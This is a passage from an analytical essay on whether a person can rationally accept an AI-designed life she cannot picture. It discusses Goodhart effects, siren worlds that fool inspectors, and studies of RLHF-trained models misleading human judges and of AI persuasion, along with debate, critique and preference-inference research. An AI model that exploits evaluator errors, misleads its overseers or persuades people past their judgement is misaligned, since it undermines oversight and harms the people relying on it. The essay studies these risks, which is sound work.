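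*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes two ways an AI's mind could be alien, which people often confuse. An AI might produce ideas that humans were unlikely to come up with but can understand once they hear them. It might also organise what it knows by distinctions that humans can't represent at all. An AI's impressive new ideas are therefore poor evidence that it has concepts beyond human reach, because people had to understand the ideas to be impressed by them.

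Another reply to the analogy is that ants' main limitation is their inability to communicate with people. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, or leave a kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, and feeding a million of them would cost only a few dollars a day. This trade doesn't happen because nobody can propose it to the ants, but an AI could talk to people. The argument is fairly convincing about trade, since "go over there and we'll leave you alone" needs very few concepts, but judging a design needs many more. In Conitzer's fourth memoir, some communication is possible, and the humans still can't explain infection.

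But unlike his ants, Mara has language, so she can understand part of an explanation and know which part she is missing. A patient who can't follow how a drug works can still understand that it will make her sleepy and that she mustn't drive. Mara can ask whether she will still see her brother, whether she can leave, and what the AI will do if she says she has changed her mind. Because these questions are about ordinary life, she could understand honest answers even if the reasons behind the design were far beyond her. But somebody has to choose which parts to tell her, and only the AI knows all of them.

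### Designs that pass inspection

A thought experiment from alignment research suggests that even if Mara understands and likes everything the AI tells her, her approval might be very weak evidence that the design is good.

In the thought experiment, a superintelligent AI with evil intentions has to design future worlds and show them to people, who get whichever world they approve. The AI must be honest about how to bring each world about, but it can choose which worlds to show. It designs a siren world, which is irresistibly attractive and conceals terrible suffering. The world might seem strange and a little frightening at first. As an inspector looks closer, she feels that she is discovering what she has always valued, and every doubt she raises gets an answer that makes her like the world more. The suffering is in some part too complicated for her to examine. The values, hunches, statistics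 and trick questions she uses to judge the world are much simpler than the world itself, so a clever enough designer can satisfy all of them and still hide suffering in the many details they don't cover.

A search program with no intentions could find a siren world as readily as an evil AI could. If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds for the one that best satisfies the inspector could find it.

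Good worlds may be easier to find than siren worlds, because a siren world has to contain both the suffering and the machinery for concealing it. But there is also the danger of a marketing world, which is the world that does best at impressing inspectors and needn't hide anything evil. A world full of puppets who announced all day how happy they were might look better on inspection than a really good world, where people don't do that. Adding more checks doesn't remove the problem. If a world has to pass a statistical summary, then an automated test, then a human interview, an unlimited search will find the world that is best at passing all three.

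Mara's case is smaller but similar. Suppose the AI considers a billion possible lives and offers the one whose description she would accept most eagerly. A life with a companion she slowly comes to trust over eight years might be excellent but sound dull. The AI will probably choose a life that sounds wonderful in the first hour, and its search doesn't ensure that the eighth year will be good.

### What a high score is worth

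How much this matters depends on the inspector's mistakes. Suppose each design has a true value for Mara, and her score for it is that value plus an error. The values and errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. They are also independent, so nobody can predict her error from a design's true value.

The variance of a score, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then 1 + 1 = 2, so the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scored of 1,000 designs therefore has an expected score of

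3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so a design's true value is on average half its score, or about 2.3 for the winning design.

Mara should expect the life to be half as good as it looked, but she has still chosen well. A random design would be worth 0 on average, and the best of the 1,000 would be worth only about 3.2 even if she could see true values perfectly. Searching more designs also helps. The best-scored of a million would, on average, score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4.

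Her errors are probably larger than this, because she has never lived anything like these lives. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the variance of the scores is 1 + 9 = 10, and true value accounts for only a tenth of it. The highest-scoring of 1,000 designs would score about 10 and be worth about 1. Mara would be much more impressed than before and would get a much worse life, though still a better one than if she had picked at random.

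All these figures assume that enormous errors almost never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme results are rare, but much less so than in a normal one. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, the true values have much lighter tails, and the two are independent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if someone accepts only designs that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold, the expected true value of the accepted designs falls back to the average for all designs. The paper also proves that the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises if the errors have light enough tails and are independent of value, and there is no upper limit on how good a design can be.

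Suppose, for example, that the designs' true values are still normally distributed but Mara's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has very heavy tails. The top score among 1,000 designs is typically in the hundreds, with a median of about 460, while hardly any design has a true value above 4. Almost all of the winning score is error, so the winner's expected true value is close to 0, about the same as if Mara had picked at random.

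With these errors, a design that scores 3 has an expected true value of about 0.7, one that scores 10 has about 0.2, and one that scores 460 has less than 0.01. Beyond a fairly modest level, a higher score means a lower expected true value. Mara's errors might follow this pattern if most explanations mislead her slightly and a few ruin her judgement completely, for example by making the companion sound like her dead mother.

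Nobody knows which kind of errors people would make about designed lives. Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models, programs trained to predict how highly people would rate a piece of text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed for both random strings and text written by a language model, though one set of results was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only small gains. These results are reassuring about those two programs, but they are weak evidence about the errors a person would make when listening to a superhuman AI.

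They also warn that errors and true values are probably not independent in practice. In Mara's case, the AI might have to choose between making a design good and making it sound good. The designs with the largest errors would then tend to be the worse ones, and her scores could mislead her badly even without heavy tails. The errors could also go the other way, if the best lives are so unfamiliar that they sound worse than they are.

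### Searching less hard

One remedy is satisficing, which means accepting a design that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Mara could mark every design she thinks is really good and pick one of them at random. Siren worlds and marketing worlds get extreme scores, but they are rare, so she would probably not pick one.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, she satisfices by picking at random among designs that score between 2 and 4. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, her choice is worth about 1.3 on average, compared with 2.3 for the top-scored of 1,000 designs. With Cauchy errors, her choice is worth about 0.7, compared with almost nothing for the top-scored design. She doesn't know which kind of errors she makes, so it seems reasonable to accept the lower value under normal errors as protection against Cauchy errors, unless she has good grounds to trust her judgement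 of extreme cases.

She could also limit how many designs she considers. A thousand random worlds are unlikely to include a siren world or a marketing world, but they are also unlikely to include anything very good. Finding a good one might take a trillion, and the risk of including a siren or marketing world grows with the number she considers. It may be better to build the options from a few decisions that people already know are important. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.6 million. That is few enough that a siren world probably isn't among them, and because the decisions matter, the combinations are more likely than random worlds to include an acceptable one. This approach fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that tries to maximise people's approval.

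Both remedies work only if nobody has already done the dangerous search. Mara gains little by inspecting ten designs in a relaxed frame of mind if the AI picked those ten from a billion because they would appeal to her. She also needs to know how the AI produced the options, and she may have no way to check its explanation.

### When approval and correctness come apart

Researchers have tested some of this on existing AI systems. Developers usually train chatbots to please people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are predicted to rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained small models, now several generations old, to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. They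 hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Every task had a known correct result, so they could count how often the judges were fooled.

After the models' training, the judges approved the story answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and the programs 14 points more often, although correctness barely improved. The judges also got worse at spotting mistakes. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests the students tried.

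The study became a standard illustration of the danger, but its evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code. The training had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the correct answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The program that gave the rewards didn't receive the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna's team fixed these problems in one version of the task, and also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design.

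Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the study with human judges, and they fixed only one of its three versions. They agree that training on approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they argue that the original figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

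The judge's access to the facts seems to be what matters. Telling the truth was a good way for the model to earn rewards when the whole story was available, but it had little chance of learning to be right when most of the story was missing. In a further run that kept the newer model but cut the stories again, its accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't start to mislead. Someone judging unlived lives is also missing most of the story. The experiments don't show that an AI trained on Mara's approval would deceive her, but nobody could rely on the training to make its descriptions accurate.

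### Persuasion

If Mara asks the AI about the companion, the conversation may change what she thinks, whether or not it informs her. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this effect can be in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated how far they agreed with a statement about British policy, talked with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

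The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did just as well as debaters who had been coached for eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. The AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation under those limits, compared with about 37 without them.

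The number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This is worrying for Mara, because asking more questions and getting longer answers, which would normally seem responsible, might just expose her to more persuasion.

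When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. Waiting is therefore a simple precaution for Mara. If she still wants the companion six months after the last conversation about it, that conversation probably has less influence on her wish. For this to work, the AI would need to avoid the subject in the meantime. The smaller effect doesn't show that people became better informed, since they may have forgotten true and false claims alike.

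These people were paid strangers talking about politics, and most had little reason to resist. Mara would have much more at stake and might be harder to persuade. But in a fourth experiment, which involved real money, the AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised their donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. An AI with years of Mara's messages would also know her much better than these systems knew their participants.

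### Help from other AIs

If unaided people are poor judges of what an AI tells them, other AIs might help. In critique, an AI points out flaws in a piece of work and a person decides whether they are real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for them.

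The best-known test of debate, Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used the same kind of story questions as Wen's study. Judges followed a debate between two models that had access to the story, which the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

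Results are weaker when the judge lacks ability and not just information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones. Debate again helped with texts that the judges couldn't see. When the judges could already see everything, debate had mixed results compared with letting them answer alone. Mara lacks both information and ability, so debate would probably help her with some questions and not others. It might work well for "can I leave after a month?", since an opponent could quote the part of the design that stops her. It would help much less with whether the eighth year will feel lonely, because there is no text to quote.

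If listeners respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are true, as the persuasion results suggest, a dishonest debater could win by saying more. Both sides should therefore have the same length limit, and the judge needs a way to check claims without relying on either debater, which the verified quotations provided.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on questions with known answers, because otherwise they can't tell whether the help made people more accurate or just more confident. Mara's companion has no answer key, but an AI could create a partial one by designing a hundred lives and hiding a serious fault in half of them. Mara and her AI critics would then try to identify the flawed ones. If they did well, she would have some reason to trust the critics with the real offer.

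Critics who catch every planted fault could still miss one that nobody intended. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching faults that researchers had trained a model to produce on a hidden signal, but it did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead without anyone intending it. Those models came from the training that Chandna and colleagues criticise, so the failure may not be typical.

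## The argument from a better model of the person

Mara can't picture life with the companion and can't fully check its design. She might still have a good reason to accept it if the AI knows her well enough to tell what she would love. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Facts about a person's mind fix how they would respond to an outcome, and they know only some of these facts.
2. A good enough model of the person predicts these responses better than the person does, even when the outcome is new to everyone.
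3. An outcome that the person would respond to in the right way counts as something they prefer, even if they never thought of it.
4. An AI can search far more outcomes than any person can, so it will find some that they prefer to anything they can name.

The conclusion is that failing to imagine an outcome is no reason to reject it.

Different writers hold different premises of this argument. Sharadin thinks an experience feels as it does because of outward events and what the person is like, which is close to premise 1. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx supports premise 2 in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He thinks it can, because values have a structure that lets an AI infer some from others. For example, if Mara values her brother's trust,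 she probably won't want a companion that repeats his secrets. Yudkowsky holds something like premise 3 when he says that Fred in some sense wants box B. Philosophers usually defend that premise with theories of idealised preferences. The commenter who wanted a designer to search the whole space of possible minds relied on premise 4.

The conclusion is slightly too strong even if every premise is true. When Mara can't picture a life, she also can't notice the AI's mistakes about it, so she has a reason to want better evidence from another source. But the argument would still show that her inability to picture the life doesn't count against the companion itself.

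### Whether there is a response to predict

Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, and don't look up an answer they already had. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

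The bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). Students often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when pricing each bet separately. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. An AI trying to infer which bet they preferred would get one answer from their choices and another from their prices.

People can lack a settled view even of whether an unfamiliar experience is good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2006) asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. Both groups then learned that the reading was free. About 35% of the first group wanted to come, compared with 8% of the second.

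None of these students had heard the reading, so this is evidence only about judgements made in advance. Judgements made afterwards seem more stable, but framing affects them too. In *Marketing Actions Can Modulate Neural Representations of Experienced Pleasantness* (2008), Plassmann and colleagues found that people who tasted the same wine twice enjoyed it more when they believed it cost $90 than when they believed it cost $10.

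Premise 1 can still hold if "facts about a person's mind" is changed to "facts about a person's mind and how the outcome reaches them". Mara's response may be perfectly predictable once the AI has decided how to introduce the companion, what to call it and what to mention first. But the AI is then partly choosing the response it predicts. Mara could ask it to forecast her reaction under twenty different introductions, some of them unflattering. The forecast mostly reflects what she is like if she ends up treasuring the companion in nineteen of them, but it mostly reflects the introduction if she does so in only three.

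### What perfect prediction leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if the AI could predict everything Mara will ever do, in any situation, it still might not know what she wants. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which records how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into actions, subject to the person's biases and mistakes. The AI observes only the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

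Say Mara phones her brother on most Sundays. Here are some ways to split that behaviour:

- She loves him and is fairly sensible, but she sometimes forgets.
- She values nothing at all, and this is just what she does.
- She values exactly the actions she takes, including the forgetting, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants to hurt him, and is so reliably wrong about how to do it that she does the opposite.

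All of these predict the same phone calls, so watching her for longer won't help. To show how badly the AI could do, Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. If the AI knows nothing about how rational she is, then whatever it does, she might have values by which its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the largest possible.

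Scientists faced with several explanations of the same data often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they argue that this preference doesn't let the AI pick out the sensible split. Applying a planner to a set of values gives back the behaviour, so no split can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. The split in which Mara values nothing and the one in which she values doing exactly what she does each add almost nothing to that description, so both are among the simplest. The split in which she wants to hurt her brother is the sensible one with her values and her planner both reversed, so it is about as simple. The sensible split is probably longer than the first two, because it also has to record which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and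 Mindermann call this last claim a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly informal.

The paper concludes that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to value or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. One might be that people who cry after a decision usually regret it. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want, but they don't agree completely. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle about gambles, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Mara's own opinion about which of her choices were mistakes might change with the order of the questions she's asked.

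This matters less in everyday cases. An AI that has learned from a vast amount of human writing has picked up most people's assumptions about each other, so it won't conclude that Mara hates her brother. It might also learn something from her brain, which Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't rule out because it is only about behaviour. But people developed their shared assumptions by watching ordinary lives. They know roughly what it means when a wife stops telling her husband about her day, but they have no settled view of what it would mean if Mara stopped talking to a companion that could already tell what she was about to say. The AI might predict her silence correctly and still have no agreed way to tell whether it reflected contentment or loss.

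### Caring about things the AI's picture may not contain

Mara's values are about the world as she understands it, and the AI may understand it quite differently. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this difficulty the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows a person pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that the pictures barely show. The person ranks the worlds about equally, though he would much prefer the one without the genocide. He cares about the killing itself, which he can't see, and the AI has only his opinion of the pictures. As *the pointers problem distilled* points out, an AI that relies on such rankings will aim at people's estimates of how well their values are satisfied. It will therefore treat suffering that they can't see as acceptable.

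When the AI predicts that Mara will treasure the companion, it is predicting how she will feel about what she believes the companion is. If she wants the companion to care about her, a forecast that she will be delighted in year eight is only evidence that she will think it does.

Asking the AI to aim at the fact rather than at a person's belief about it raises a further difficulty. The things people value are often parts of their own explanation of the world, and a better explanation may not contain them. Wentworth calls these things latent variables because people infer them and don't observe them directly. For example, a widow might leave food at her husband's grave because she wants his spirit to be content. An AI that is sure there are no spirits has nothing in its model of the world that her wish could refer to. If she came to agree with the AI, she might stop leaving the food, decide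 that she had been honouring his memory all along, or carry on as before. Before then, there may be no fact about which of these responses her wish implies.

The AI could easily identify Mara's brother and her wish to leave after a month in its model of the world, but "care" is harder to identify. A companion unlike any human might contain a million interacting processes, none of which is clearly caring or clearly not. If Mara's idea of caring doesn't determine whether such a companion cares, a better model of her won't reveal her answer, because she doesn't have one yet.

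### How well people predict their own feelings

Premise 2 compares the model's predictions with the person's own, which are often not very accurate. *Immune Neglect* (1998), by Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, reports that young academics expected to be much happier in the years after getting a permanent post than after being refused one. Academics who had been through the decision in the previous few years were about equally happy either way.

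Some of this error may come from how researchers ask the questions. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that when people are asked to predict how they will feel after an event, such as losing an election, they often predict how they will feel about the event. Researchers later ask how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. When both questions were clearly about the event, people predicted the strength of their feelings much more accurately. So people are probably better at predicting their feelings than the early studies suggested.

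A more direct test compares imagination with another person's report. For *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) arranged five-minute speed dates. Before meeting a man, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date. Some women saw his photograph and profile, while others saw only a stranger's rating of how much she had enjoyed her own date with him. The women who saw only the rating made errors about half as large. Even so, about three quarters of the women thought the photograph and profile were the better guide.

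This is striking because a single rating is about as crude as a model can be, and it contains nothing about the woman making the prediction. But the rating came from someone who had already met the man, and nobody has met Mara's companion. The experiment supports the claim that imagination is a poor guide, but its remedy requires a report from someone who has experienced the outcome, and a new outcome has no such report.

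### Predicting attraction

The AI claims to know that a particular companion will suit a particular woman. The nearest human equivalent is predicting who will be attracted to whom. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) tried to do this in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* About 350 single people filled in more than 100 measures of their traits and what they wanted in a partner, then went on four-minute speed dates and rated how attracted they were to each person they met.

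The researchers divided attraction into how keen a person is on others in general, how popular a person is with others in general, and how much one person likes another beyond what these two tendencies explain. The third part is what people usually mean by chemistry. A machine-learning program predicted 4% to 18% of the differences in keenness and 7% to 27% of the differences in popularity, but it couldn't predict chemistry at all.

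That counts against premise 2 but doesn't refute it. The program had questionnaires from a few hundred people, while Mara's AI has years of her messages and the sound of her voice. Chemistry might depend on things people can't report about themselves, such as how long they pause before laughing. Unlike a matchmaker, the AI can also build one of the two parties and adjust it as it goes. If Mara doesn't find the companion's jokes funny in the first week, the companion can tell different ones in the second. With enough adjustment, the AI hardly needs to forecast anything, though Mara's eventual attachment would then be weaker evidence that it had understood her from the start.

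### Models of individual people

Researchers have begun to use language models to simulate particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The simulations matched people's answers to a long-running social survey about 69% of the time. The people themselves gave the same answers two weeks later only about 81% of the time, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers (69 ÷ 81). Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and race scored about 71% on the same measure. The interview simulations did less well at predicting how people played economic games for money.

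*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when researchers changed the cover story, added options or moved to a new kind of task. But Centaur usually predicts a person's next choice from that person's earlier choices in the task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Centaur simulates a whole experiment without those choices, its behaviour differs from people's in systematic ways. Forecasting forty years with a companion is closer to simulating a whole experiment than to predicting the next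 choice.

The hardest test so far is *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025). Each digital twin was a language model that answered as one particular person, using that person's earlier answers to about 500 questions. In 19 new studies, some of which used material that nobody had seen before, the twins were about 75% accurate, but simulations with only demographic facts did equally well. People answer many questions alike, so a guess at the typical answer is often nearly right. The correlation between the twins' answers and their own person's answers is more relevant because it measures how well the twins captured differences between people. It averaged about 0.2, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of those differences (0.2² = 0.04). The detailed personal information improved the correlation, but not by enough to capture what was distinctive about each person.

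Better systems exist now, and some writers think the limit is the method rather than the people. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2026) proposes language models that imitate their owner's values and keep learning from corrections. Gwern suggests that the main differences between people's personalities and moral values might take only kilobits to record, where a kilobit is 1,000 yes-or-no answers. The difficulty is choosing the right questions. Twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one person from about a million (2²⁰), whereas a million words of someone's emails might never reveal what they think about forgiveness. So an AI should keep asking about whatever it is least sure of.

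This is plausible for broad traits, but Mara's reaction to the companion could depend on some small thing that no broad trait captures, as chemistry between people seems to. Gwern also complains that a leading model of 2026 imitates his writing worse than GPT-3 did in 2020, despite having far more of it to learn from. He blames the training that turns models into polite assistants. This is only one writer's impression, and it is about style, but it suggests that general intelligence doesn't automatically produce a good model of a particular person.

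Casual conversation can also reveal a fair amount. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with a friendly AI for about a month, sending 159 messages each on average. The AI had no instructions to find out their values. The researchers then had a model answer questions as each participant would, including questions the participants used to judge possible friends. Each person rated four unlabelled answers on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One answer was based on their chats, one on a values questionnaire, one on a deliberately opposite personality and one on no personal information.

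With these ratings converted to a scale from 0% to 100%, the answers based on chats scored 77%, those based on the questionnaire 73%, the impersonal ones 51%, and the opposite personality 35%. As Yun and colleagues note, these percentages measure how much people felt that an answer resembled them, not how often the AI was right. A participant who talked mostly about her job pointed out that the AI would know her mostly through her job.

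The AI also filled in the values questionnaire on each person's behalf. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of about 0.58 between the AI's scores and people's own, with 63.6% of the AI's answers within one point. On a six-point scale, random guessing would be that close about 44% of the time if every answer were equally common. The AI's accuracy is decent for a 2025 model after a month of small talk, but far too low for designing somebody's life.

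When 20 people compared the AI's chart of their values with their own, without knowing which was which, 5 preferred the AI's. One discovered that she had misread some questions that the AI had read correctly. Another said that, as a Korean, she tended to choose answers in the middle. These are small examples of a model correcting someone's account of herself. But other participants found the AI's reasons so persuasive that they changed their view of themselves on the spot, and some noticed that they were doing so. If Mara's AI tells her that she has always longed for this kind of closeness and she agrees, she may have had the longing already, or the AI may have created it by suggesting it.

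Most of these studies also can't show that a model predicts people better than they predict themselves. They treat each person's own answers as correct, so a model can at best match them. To do better, it has to predict something the person can get wrong, such as how they will feel next year. *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) came closer. It found that personality scores a program worked out from people's Facebook likes predicted some outcomes better than the scores people gave themselves. Those outcomes were ordinary ones, such as health and drug use, and the program had learned from thousands of other people.

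### What more data can't show

More data alone won't let an AI forecast everything, as the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Some gaps in knowledge don't shrink as a sample grows, because the missing facts are of a different kind from the facts in the sample. Economists call these identification problems.

Their example is an American election poll from May 2024. Among those who answered, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had answered. True support is the average of support among those who answered and support among everyone else, weighted by each group's share of the population. The poll didn't measure support among everyone else, who could all support Trump or all oppose him. Without further assumptions, his support could have been anything between 0.7% and 99.4%.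 A poll ten times larger with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

Pollsters get a single number by assuming that people who don't answer are like those who do and who share their age, sex and other traits. An AI does something similar if it assumes that Mara will respond to the companion as she has responded to existing things with similar features. With years of her messages, it could include thousands of features. Dominitz and Manski say there is no general reason to believe that including more features makes such an assumption safer, as statisticians sometimes argue it does. A thousand facts about how Mara treats human friends may all be irrelevant to how she would respond to a companion that isn't like a friend.

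The alternative is to assume less and settle for a range of values. Suppose Mara's present life is worth 0.5 to her on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI knows that companions of familiar kinds would be worth 0.7. If it has good grounds to think that the new kind differs from these by at most 0.1, accepting is worth between 0.6 and 0.8, and she should accept. If the difference could be as much as 0.3, accepting is worth between 0.4 and 1.0, and the choice depends on which of two sensible rules she follows. Under maximin, which compares the worst outcomes, she should refuse, since 0.4 is less than 0.5. Under minimax regret, which minimises the most she could lose by choosing wrongly, she should accept, since she could lose 0.1 by accepting and 0.5 by refusing. The recommendation therefore depends on how much the new kind could differ from familiar ones, and no amount of data about familiar companions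 can set that limit.

The AI could set the limit if it had a good theory. Engineers can predict how a bridge of a new design will behave before anyone builds it, because it obeys the same physics as existing bridges. A sufficiently detailed science of Mara's brain might make new experiences predictable in the same way. Dominitz and Manski doubt that machine learning in its current form will do better than people at finding assumptions like this. Their evidence is mostly that published methods fill in missing data using the usual convenient assumption. This seems weak evidence about an AI that can reason about its own assumptions and design experiments to test them, and they don't rule out that a future AI might find an approach nobody can now imagine. Their point about data is much stronger, since it applies to any intelligence.

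New kinds of data would help too. Mara could spend one evening with the companion, or try one of its unfamiliar features with an ordinary friend. Researchers could also test premise 2 on small unprecedented experiences. Most people, for example, have never worn a belt that buzzes on whichever side faces north. An AI could predict how 200 first-time wearers would feel about the belt after six weeks, and the wearers could predict this for themselves. To keep the test fair, the AI shouldn't have read any reports from earlier wearers. If the AI's predictions were more accurate, premise 2 would have some direct support for new experiences, though a belt is a much smaller change than a new way of living.

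Even after Mara had lived with the companion for ten years, still nobody would have seen how those years would have gone without it. She could say that she was glad, but judging whether she was better off would mean comparing her life with one she never lived.

### Searching with a weak model

Premise 4 can hold even if the AI predicts Mara's responses less accurately than she does, because a wide enough search can make up for a worse model. Suppose the values that possible lives would have for her are normally distributed, as are the errors in her predictions and the AI's. If the highest prediction is z standard deviations above the mean prediction, the life chosen will on average be rz standard deviations above the mean in true value, where r is the correlation between predictions and true values.

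Say Mara's own predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, but she can think of only ten lives. The best-looking of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so her choice is worth

0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77.

Suppose the AI's predictions have a correlation of only 0.2, like the digital twins'. The top prediction among 1,000 lives is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the AI's choice is worth 0.2 × 3.24 ≈ 0.65, which is less than hers. With 10,000 lives, the top prediction is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the AI's choice is worth about 0.77, the same as hers. With a million lives, the top prediction is about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, and the AI's choice is worth about 0.97.

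Premise 4 may be harder to satisfy than this calculation suggests, because its assumptions favor the AI. It assumes that the search doesn't turn up designs that exploit the model's errors, as siren worlds exploit an inspector's. It also treats Mara's ten lives as a random sample. They are mostly lives that many people have tried and recommended, so even a careless choice among them might be much better than average. Finally, it assumes that the correlation of 0.2 holds for strange lives as well as familiar ones. If the AI's predictions are worthless for lives unlike any that people have lived, the correlation there is zero, and choosing from a billion such lives is no better on average than picking one at random.

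### Which premises hold, and for what

The argument works best for outcomes a person hasn't considered. The widower whose daughter suggested sharing a house with friends hadn't imagined doing so, but that was no reason to reject the idea. How he would likely respond depended on things about him that she knew well, and an AI that had read about thousands of living arrangements might have suggested something even better. Once she described the house, he could picture it himself and no longer had to trust anyone's forecast.

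The evidence supports about half of premise 2 for outcomes a person hasn't experienced. People make substantial errors about their future feelings, and someone else's report can predict those feelings more accurately than their own imagination. Nobody has shown that a model can do the same without such reports to learn from. If other people have already lived a similar life, Mara could reasonably give the AI's forecast more weight than her own blank or misleading picture. If no one has, her failure to imagine the life still isn't evidence that it would be bad. But the forecast is only weak evidence that it would be good, unless the AI has a tested theory connecting the new life with familiar ones.

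For incomprehensible outcomes, almost nothing supports premise 2, and premise 1 is doubtful too. An AI might predict what Mara would say and do in such a life. But there may not yet be an answer to whether that life gives her what she cares about, if her idea of caring, or of a good life, was never definite enough to cover it.

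## What a person would want if they could imagine the outcome

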